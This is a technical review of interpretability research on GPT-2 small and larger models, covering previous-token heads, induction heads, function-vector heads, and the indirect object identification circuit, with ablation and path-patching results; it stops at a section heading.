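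L4H11 seems able to attend to the previous token without exact position vectors. In 2023, a researcher averaged GPT-2's position vectors in groups of ten, so that each group of neighbouring positions shared one vector. A head that relied on exact position vectors should then have been unable to tell the previous token from the others in its group, but on a sample of web text the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly changed. The model's output also still reflected word order. When asked to repeat " apple orange", the model gave more than 99 per cent probability to "apple" or a variant of it as the first word, and it gave "orange" an equally high probability when the two words were swapped. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. A quick look at the other heads suggested that two in layer 0, L0H4 and L0H7, did need the exact vectors, which makes sense because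 there is no earlier layer to supply the order of tokens within a group.

The researcher's explanation was that later layers get the missing information from the causal mask. Suppose an early head attends equally to every position it can see. At position $i$ it outputs the average of $i$ values, $a_i$, and at the next position it outputs

$$a_{i+1} = a_i + \frac{v_{i+1} - a_i}{i+1}.$$

The output changes only slightly from each position to the next, so neighbouring positions have similar hidden states. Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Information Can Emerge Through Causal Attention Making Nearby Token Embeddings Similar*, observed this similarity in transformers without position vectors, including untrained ones with random weights.

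To test the explanation in GPT-2, the researcher left the position vectors intact but stopped every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's attention pattern, so the head depends on information that earlier heads read from the previous position. The test can't show that this information is the kind of average just described, because blocking those connections also stops earlier previous-token heads from copying anything else.

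The attention scores of L2H2 and L3H3 suggest in more detail how these heads pick out the previous token. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports that GPT-2's position vectors trace out a helix, and the position information in later hidden states forms a similar one. Near the current position, the heads' scores rise along the helix, so later tokens score higher than earlier ones. The mask removes all tokens after the current one, which would leave the current token with the highest score. But the heads also give low scores to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token scores highest.

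In an invented example, four positions, ending at the current one, have scores of −3, −2, −1 and 0. A penalty of 3 for matching the current token lowers the last score to −3. The softmax then gives the previous token 61 per cent of the attention and the current token 8 per cent. If the previous token is the same word as the current one, the penalty also lowers its score, to −4. Its share falls to 7 per cent, and the token two places back gets the largest share, 53 per cent.

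L4H11 has trouble finding the previous token when a word occurs twice in a row, as this account predicts if L4H11 relies on the earlier heads. L4H11 gives the previous token a high score, whereas the earlier heads give the current token a low one. The researcher concluded that L4H11 combines the rougher signals of six earlier heads, including L1H0, L2H2 and L3H3. In support of this, averaging the position information in the hidden states in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's pattern, while doing the same just before L4H11 did little harm.

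The researcher tested whether the output depends on L4H11, which attention patterns alone can't show, by prompting GPT-2 to repeat " ninja turtle pirate". After "ninja", the model gave "turtle" a probability of 99 per cent. The researcher then redirected L4H11's attention so that "pirate", instead of "turtle", received the information that it followed "ninja". This made little difference until the researcher also doubled the head's output, which raised "pirate" to 65 per cent and lowered "turtle" to 26 per cent. L4H11 can therefore affect which word the model copies, but at its normal strength other heads seem to outweigh it. Most of this evidence comes from attention plots for a single text and a few prompts, so it supports the mechanism more strongly than it supports the mechanism's importance in ordinary prediction.

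### Position from an almost empty token

L4H11 is also part of a circuit that García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo found in GPT-2 small (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). They wrote 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should continue with "WVZ". They made up the acronyms because the model could have memorised real ones. Each word has two tokens, its capital letter and the rest. On average, the right letter's logit was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong capital, or odds of about 9 to 1.

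García-Carrasco and colleagues found the circuit by replacing words or letters in a prompt and patching the resulting activations into the original run. Four heads, which they call letter movers (L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4), matter for predicting all three letters of the acronym. At the position where the model must produce a letter, these heads attend mainly to the capital of the corresponding word. Their weights also fit this role, since their combined value and output matrices turn a capital letter at the start of a word into a higher logit for the same letter inside an acronym.

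The other four heads carry information about the preceding word. L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11 move its capital letter to the position of the current word's capital, and L5H8, helped by two of the letter movers, moves it from there to the position where the model makes its prediction. García-Carrasco and colleagues call the first three "fuzzy" previous-token heads. The term comes from *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023), which uses it for heads that attend to the last few tokens and sometimes the current one. In the acronym prompts, the preceding capital is two tokens back, so a head that attended only one token back could not reach it in a single step. Patching these heads had a smaller effect than patching the letter movers, probably because the model can also get the preceding capital from the part of the acronym it has already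 written.

When García-Carrasco and colleagues mean-ablated all but eight heads, the model performed as well as before or slightly better. This shows that the eight-head circuit is sufficient to copy the right letters, but the test may be easier than it sounds because all the prompts have the same layout. A mean taken separately at each position would still contain the positional information the other heads normally add.

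The letter movers need that information most for the first letter, when there is no earlier letter to use. García-Carrasco and colleagues first swapped the position vectors of the first and third capitals, which hardly changed L8H11's attention. They then tested the start token, a special marker placed before the text. For each head, they swapped the attention weights that the first and third capitals give to the start token. This lowered the logit difference for some heads.

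When they made the swap in every head that had lowered it by at least 1 per cent, L8H11's attention for the first letter shifted away from the first word. This swap and a swap of the position vectors together changed the average prediction from the first word's letter to the third's. The swapped weights caused most of the shift in attention.

The start token's hidden state is the same in every prompt, so it can't provide information about the words. If $v_0$ is its value vector and $\alpha_{i0}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives it, a head adds $\alpha_{i0} W_O v_0$ to the hidden state at $i$. This vector always has the same direction, but its length is proportional to the weight. A head that scores all tokens about equally gives the start token a weight of about 1/2 at the second position, 1/5 at the fifth and 1/10 at the tenth, so a later head can use the length to estimate how far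 into the text a token is.

Heimersheim and Janiak had found a similar mechanism in a smaller model that completes the documentation of Python functions. One head has to select the more recent of two variable names. Its attention changed significantly when they swapped the attention patterns of an earlier head, L0H4, at the two names, but not when they swapped the names' position vectors. L0H4's attention scores are roughly constant, so the weight it gives to each token falls as the text gets longer.

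The evidence in GPT-2 small is narrower. Swapping the first and second capitals, or the second and third, had almost no effect. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that these pairs are too close together for the swap to change much. This fits the arithmetic, since the steps between 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 are large but those further into a text are tiny. Such a signal could give the model its rough position near the start of a prompt, but would be a poor way to pick out the previous token hundreds of positions later. It also complicates Vig and Belinkov's practice of treating attention to the first token as "null", since the exact size of that weight can still give later heads information about position.

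## Completing a repeated pattern: induction heads and in-context learning

When a text repeats itself, a language model can predict the next token by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once and the model reaches "Mrs" again, "Dursley" is a good guess. Induction heads do this copying, using information that previous-token heads have already moved. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from earlier text in the same input. Later experiments support the copying account much better than this broader claim.

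### Two heads in two layers

Suppose a model has just reached the second A in the sequence A B … A, where each letter is a token. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends to A and adds a vector to B's hidden state that marks it as "preceded by A". In a later layer, an induction head computes its keys from hidden states that contain these marks. Its query at the second A matches the key at B, so it attends to B. Its value and output matrices then raise the logit of the attended token, B, which makes the model more likely to predict B next.

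The same steps can be written as a score. Let $e(t)$ be the vector for token $t$, and let $t_j$ be the token at position $j$. Ignoring everything else in the hidden states, the induction head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij} = \big(W_Q\, e(t_i)\big) \cdot \big(W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1})\big),$$

where the matrices marked "prev" belong to the previous-token head. The score compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$, and $t_j$ itself doesn't appear in it. In an induction head, these matrices combine to give a high score when the two tokens are the same. Suppose a match scores 4 and anything else scores 0. At the end of A B C A, only B follows an earlier A, so B gets $e^4/(e^4 + 3)$, or 95 per cent, of the attention.

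An ordinary attention head in the first layer can't complete a repeated pattern. The text A B C D A should continue with B, and C B A D A should continue with D. But the hidden states entering the first layer encode only each token and its position, so the keys at B and D and the final query are the same in both texts. The head must therefore divide its attention between B and D in the same ratio both times, so it can't favour B in the first text and D in the second. To do that, it needs an earlier layer to add information about the preceding token to each hidden state.

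GPT-2 may also build induction heads in another way. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" route, in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position vector to the second. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to B. Here the extra information enters through the query instead of the key. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained can't use this route because they don't add position vectors to the hidden state.

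Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how complete the two-head account is in small two-layer, attention-only models. Adam Scherlis describes the results in a comment that accompanies the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99 per cent of the increase. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token avoided about 65 per cent, and allowing the head to match two tokens in a row added another 10 points. This left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

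### Finding induction heads in GPT-2

The mechanism is hard to identify from the weights of larger models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens rules out simpler heads that attend to any earlier word that would fit well in the sentence.

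Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ranked GPT-2 small's heads by a test of this kind. The top five were L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10, all near the middle of the network. Wang also gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. On the first block, its average loss was 12.61 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats it would get by giving every token equal probability, presumably because it was trained on ordinary text. On the copy, its loss fell to 0.21 nats, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 81 per cent. GPT-2 small can therefore accurately copy a sequence it did not see in training.

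Induction heads differ in how much matching text it takes to make them respond strongly. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* compared L5H1 and L5H5, two layer-5 heads that look alike on the standard test. L5H5 responds strongly when a single token repeats, while L5H1 responds much more when at least two tokens in a row match. A longer match is better evidence that the text is repeating. "The" may occur forty times on a page with a different noun after each one, but a repeated "in the" or "Privet Drive, were" leaves fewer likely next words.

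The same study surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 per cent of them have several unrelated roles. "Induction head" therefore describes one thing a head does, and ablating the head may also remove its other roles.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. They tracked this score through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model's geometric mean probability for the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

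In-context learning improved sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens (between 1 and 3 billion in the small models). Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training loss showed a bump. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

Individual predictions changed as expected if the models had begun copying. In Olsson and colleagues' example, the opening of a Harry Potter book, a model predicted the last token of "The Dursleys" much better after the change because the name had appeared before. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

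The timing alone can't show that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might be learning a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point, with induction heads as only one of several results. The researchers also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each larger model, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous.

### Letting one layer do the work of two

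Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, every token carries its predecessor's key. A head that matches the current token to earlier copies will then attend to the token after each copy, so a single layer can perform induction.

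With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement that they otherwise miss, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The improvement requires a key that reflects the preceding token. The one-layer result is good evidence that it doesn't require a general ability to combine heads across layers, because a one-layer model has no earlier attention layer.

The experiment is less informative about larger models, because Olsson and colleagues report smeared-key models with only one or two layers. They conclude that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. A model with more layers could rely on induction at first and later on another mechanism, while its in-context learning score stayed at 0.4.

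The score is a difference between two losses, so it might not show such a change. By this measure, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model learn about the same amount from context, though the larger model predicts better at every position. Most of its advantage appears within the first ten tokens, which the score does not include.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) provide another example in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained a "looped" model, which runs one block of layers twice, and an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters. The looped model's loss fell more between the 50th token and later ones, which would give it the better score, but its loss was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the sequence.

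### Removing the heads one at a time

Ablation is the most direct test, and Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on models with one to six layers. They removed each head in turn at many points in training and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. In the attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the sudden change to the end of training.

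These ablations were pattern-preserving, so they don't measure how a head affects where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore look unimportant for copying that depends on it.

Removing most of the non-induction heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can often predict a token from either general knowledge of the language or a repetition in the text. When an ablation damages the first ability, the second contributes more, so predictions of late tokens worsen less than predictions of early ones and the gap between them grows. An ablation can therefore raise the score while making the model worse.

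Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence according to the kind of model and the strength of the claim:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

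The grades for models with MLPs are lower because the effects of separate heads can no longer simply be added together. An MLP might use input from two heads but work reasonably well with one, so removing either one alone would do little and both would look unimportant. Alternatively, removing a head might shift the MLP's inputs enough to disrupt it, even if the head carried no useful information. One induction head in the six-layer model with MLPs had the opposite effect from the rest, and Olsson and colleagues couldn't explain it. They didn't ablate the large models. Larger models have more heads and each run takes more compute, so they estimate that the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33.

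GPT-2 belongs with the large models in the table, which have MLPs and range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Part of the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in these models comes from heads that do more than copy. When a text repeats a sentence in another language, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model attends to the earlier word whose translation should come next. Another head, given lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the types of the two words, puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same types of words. Both heads also pass the standard copying test. These examples make it plausible that induction contributes to more abstract tasks, but they are too few to show how much of in-context learning works this way.

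The text-deletion experiments in O'Connor and Andreas's study give mixed support to the idea that models copy earlier sequences. The order of distant words mattered, as expected. But models given only the content words of distant text did slightly better than models given the full text, which is harder to reconcile with copying. Olsson and colleagues reply that this happened only after retraining on altered text, and that their claim concerns models trained on natural text.

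### Function-vector heads and learning from examples

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model will often answer "late". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads are responsible for this as well, comparing them with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate.

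To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, giving something like "hot: short, tall: cold", so that the examples no longer showed the task. Finally they ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ and replaced the output of one head $a$ with its average $\bar{a}$ from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the model's output for the right answer $y$:

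$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

A high score means the head's average output contains enough information about the task to compensate for the shuffled examples. Adding up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a function vector. Adding this vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network restored most of the accuracy on shuffled prompts in most models.

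Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including all four sizes of GPT-2. In each model, they took the top 2 per cent of heads for induction and the top 2 per cent for function vectors, which is about three heads per list in GPT-2 small. In seven models no head was on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The two measures are still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

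This overlap can mislead an ablation study. When Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. They then repeated the test but left the top function-vector heads intact. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random ones. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when the top induction heads were left intact. The drop in the first test seems to have come mainly from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads.

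The result for late-token loss was different:

| Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on tasks with ten examples | Function-vector heads matter more, but at 70 million parameters the two have similar effects | Function-vector heads matter much more |
| Fall in loss from the 50th to the 500th token | Below 160 million parameters, neither kind clearly matters more than random heads | Above 345 million parameters, induction heads matter more, by a margin that shrinks with size |

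GPT-2 small is in the left-hand column, so this study doesn't confirm that the model's induction heads produce most of its in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues define it. The disagreement may come partly from differences in method. Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads and replaced their outputs with averages, while Olsson and colleagues removed single heads, set their outputs to zero and froze the later attention patterns. Yin and Steinhardt also took their averages from the few-shot tasks, and these may differ from what a head outputs on ordinary text.

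The few-shot accuracy comparison is slightly biased toward function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads because intervening on them changes answers in few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by where they attend. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, so the result isn't circular, but heads chosen for their effect on this kind of task should still affect accuracy more than heads chosen by attention pattern. The near-zero effect of induction heads in the larger models is more informative because it doesn't depend on the comparison with function-vector heads.

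Induction heads may nevertheless help models develop function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and then lost them, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards.

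Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is an early step towards the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also does a lot of damage, which is evidence against this second explanation. No one has tested either explanation directly, which would require preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

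The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model was built. Besides the looped model, Kapl and colleagues trained a "grown" model, which starts with four layers and repeatedly adds four more, copied from existing ones. Most of its strong induction heads at the end of training descended from heads that already acted as induction heads in the early stages. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, on both few-shot tasks and late tokens. Function-vector heads also remained important. Kapl and colleagues' main comparison is at 3 billion parameters, so it provides little direct evidence about GPT-2, but it shows that a model's size alone doesn't determine how important its induction heads are.

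### Copying after the main heads are gone

Copying a random sequence is a narrower ability than either kind of in-context learning, and there is stronger evidence that induction heads cause it. Wang measured it as the average loss on the first random block minus the average loss on the copy. This difference is 12.40 nats in GPT-2 small. Mean-ablating the five main induction heads removed 60.8 per cent of it, while ablating five random heads from the same layers typically removed 0.5 per cent.

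To find what supports the remaining 39 per cent, Wang used the model's weights to estimate which heads can pass information to which. If $W$ is the matrix that determines what one head writes and $R$ is the matrix through which a later head reads, the strength of the connection is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ is high when the later head is sensitive to the directions in which the earlier one writes most strongly. For randomly oriented matrices, the average of $C^2$ is exactly 1 divided by the width of the hidden state, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small. Each pair of heads has three possible connections, through the later head's queries, keys or values. Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512, judged against other connections of the same kind that span the same number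 of layers.

The known mechanism is visible in this map, which was made without running any text through the model. L4H11, the previous-token head, connects more strongly than any other head to the keys of each of the five induction heads. A standard clustering method divides the connected heads into five communities, one of which has 30 heads and includes all five induction heads. Mean-ablating all 30 heads removed 94.7 per cent of the copying gain, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets of 30 heads from the same layers. The loss on the repeated block rose from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, while the loss on the first block hardly changed.

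Wang also removed parts of the community, separately and together. Removing L4H11 alone destroys 1.9 per cent. Removing the 24 heads that are neither L4H11 nor induction heads destroys 13.5 per cent, which is within the range of the random sets Wang compared them with. Removing all 25 heads together destroys 72.9 per cent, far more than the 15.4 per cent the separate effects sum to. The likely reason is that L4H11 and some of the others do the same job, so the induction heads keep working unless both are removed. This fits the earlier finding that redirecting L4H11's attention barely changed which word GPT-2 small copied.

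In the larger GPT-2 models, the five main induction heads seem at first to do almost nothing:

| Model | Five induction heads removed | Whole community removed | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (30 of 144 heads) | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium (47 of 384) | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large (184 of 720) | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
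| GPT-Neo 125M (32 of 144) | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

Each percentage is the share of the model's copying gain that was lost, and a value above 100 means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first. The percentages are small for GPT-2 medium and large because the test removed five heads from every model, which is 3.5 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7 per cent in GPT-2 large. Wang interprets the smaller losses in the larger models as compensation by other heads. A simpler possibility is that the larger models have more than five good induction heads and the test left most of them in place.

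GPT-2 medium gives the clearest result after GPT-2 small, since removing its community of heads stopped it from copying and removing random heads didn't. In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of all the heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model lost far more than its ability to copy.

In GPT-Neo 125M, an open model similar in size to GPT-2 small, ablating the community removed 101.3 per cent of the gain, but ablating random heads did nearly as much damage. The result therefore doesn't show whether this community is special. Without the controls in the last two columns, it would look like the best result of all. Wang treats the model as a caveat and notes that a single dimension accounts for 43 per cent of the variation in its hidden states, which may make the model unusually fragile.

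Even in GPT-2 small, the heads in the community do more than copy. Removing all 30 raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats. Removing only the five induction heads raised it by 0.09 nats, even though the model's copying ability fell by more than half. Exact repetition is rare in most text, and the model can often predict a repeated word in other ways.

Few of the model's neurons seem to matter individually for copying. Wang ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small's MLPs by the strength of their connections to the induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced the gain by 0.6 per cent. Removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random neurons, so the MLPs contribute, but their contribution is spread across many neurons.

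### Copying in larger models

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the test that Mistry and colleagues had run on GPT-2. Each model read a random list of words followed by one word from the middle of the list. The researchers averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles of the list. Five of the models most often favoured the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. The base version of Mistral favoured the repeated word itself, and the two Llama models showed little preference.

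In the five models with a clear preference, removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores greatly reduced that preference. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, for example, the probability of the following word fell from 0.42 per cent with one such head removed to 0.02 per cent with 100 removed. Removing random heads raised this probability in seven of the eight models. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally suppress copying, so removing them gives the induction heads more influence.

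They also asked models to reproduce lists of 14 letters after seeing examples of the task. Removing induction heads hurt the Llama and Qwen models more than removing random heads did, while the Mistral and Gemma models didn't reliably learn the task even with no heads removed. This few-shot task depends on induction heads because the model has to learn to copy. The result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's because they averaged over tasks that mostly require something other than copying.

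A little evidence also suggests that some abilities don't depend on induction. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a study of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) ablated the induction circuit and found that a difference related to the written forms of words was almost unchanged, at 1.009 times its original size.

### Two directions that copying needs

Heads can pass information to each other only through the hidden state, so Wang also looked for the directions in it that copying depends on. For each direction, Wang added up how strongly all the heads, the token vectors, the position vectors and the output layer read from it or write to it. From the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang chose the two tied most strongly to position compared with token identity. Position matters because a head can't copy "the next token" without information about which tokens are next to each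 other.

If the columns of $V$ are these two directions, replacing each hidden state $x$ with

$$x - VV^\top x$$

deletes them and leaves everything at right angles to them intact. Wang applied this before every layer and before the final prediction:

| Directions deleted from GPT-2 small | Copying gain removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| The two chosen from the weights | 92.3% | 1.6 nats |
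| The two along which hidden states vary most | 87.4% | 7.0 nats |
| The two along which position vectors vary most | 31.3% | 0.4 nats |
| Two at random | 0.2% | 0.1 nats |

Ablating the directions chosen from the weights removed more than 80 per cent of the copying gain in GPT-2 medium and large as well. In GPT-2 small, the loss on the first random block rose only from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, while the loss on the copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89, so the model lost most of the benefit of the repetition.

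Copying evidently depends on these directions, but so does much of ordinary prediction. A 1.6-nat rise in loss cuts the probability of the true token to about a fifth of its previous value, whereas removing the five induction heads raises the loss by only 0.09 nats. Other components probably use the same positional information for other purposes. In GPT-Neo, removing even two random directions eliminated between 60 and 98 per cent of the copying gain, so Wang left that model out of the comparison.

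## Choosing the right name: the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

When a text offers more than one candidate to copy, the model must also choose between them. GPT-2 small could copy either name to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", but "Mary" is the sensible choice. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild*, by a team from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, explains how GPT-2 small does it with a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads. The circuit has become a standard test case, and many later studies have checked parts of it.

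The team filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, putting the repeated name first in some prompts and second in others. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of prompts. Its average probability was only 49 per cent, presumably because many of the sentences can also continue with a word such as "the", which does not affect the logit difference between the two names.

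### From the repeated name to the answer

The team proposes a three-step algorithm: find the names in the text, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. The heads carry it out at three places in the prompt.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
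| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and record where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | The final "to" | Collect this information from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
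| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | The final "to" | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for subject, the role that "John" plays in the sentence.

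The causal mask explains why the model needs so many stages. The first "John" can't receive information from the second, so the model can't detect the repetition before the second "John". But the model predicts the next word at "to", so the S-inhibition heads have to move the result there.

L4H11, L5H5 and L6H9 also take part in copying random sequences. In that task, the induction heads raise the logit of the token they attend to. In the indirect object task, they attend to "and", which would be a useless prediction after "gave a drink to". Their output is useful here because it indicates where the first "John" is.

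### Working backwards with path patching

The team found the circuit by working backward from the output, using path patching to identify the heads that feed into those already found. The altered prompts had the same templates but three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The next word should still be a name, but no name repeats, so nothing indicates which of the first two is the answer.

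The team also used the three-name prompts to compute the averages for mean ablation, separately for each template and position. These averages keep whatever the three-name prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, so a head that contributes only this fact is not part of the circuit. Averaging over the original prompts would also have kept the fact that one name repeats, and heads that detect repetition might then have looked unnecessary. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it decides to output a name.

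The team first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly lowered the logit difference, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 greatly raised it. The first three heads, called name movers, put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on the right name. The team checked that these heads copy names in general by passing the hidden states of many names through each head's value and output matrices and then through the model's output layer. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

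Next, the team patched paths into the name movers' queries, which determine where these heads attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The team then found the duplicate-token and induction heads by patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and keys, and the two previous-token heads by patching paths into the induction heads' keys.

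The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" (a token signal) or to avoid the place where "John" first occurred (a position signal). To separate these, the team replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names, a different order, or both:

| Name in the token signal | Logit difference, original position signal | Logit difference, reversed position signal |
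|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The right name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit difference is approximately the sum $2.31P + 0.99T$, where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore has more than twice as much effect as the name itself. When both signals are reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

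Adding words at the start of the prompt left the logit difference unchanged, so the position signal doesn't seem to be a token's absolute place in the text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the signal more specifically, as depending on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". This would work well for the team's templates, which all join the two names with "and", but it may not apply to sentences that introduce people in other ways.

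### Removing the name movers

The team ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. These heads have the largest positive direct effects on the answer, but ablating them reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, to about 3.4.

The team then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Several heads that had made small positive contributions now made the largest ones. The negative name movers also opposed the right answer less, and L10H7 now supported it.

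From the heads that now contributed, the team chose the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 per cent, and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while L11H2 favours the first "John". L9H7 attends to the second "John", but the paper says in one place that it copies that name and in another that it writes against it. The team calls the choice of these eight heads arbitrary and reports that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's performance.

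An ordinary ablation would have made the name movers look unimportant, even though they contribute most to choosing the right name in the intact model. The team guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, later varied the strength of the signal gradually instead of removing it. Seven of the ten heads that this could affect responded in proportion to the change, and all seven already counteracted the signal in the intact model. These heads seem not to switch on when the name movers fail, so calling them "backup" heads is misleading.

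### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

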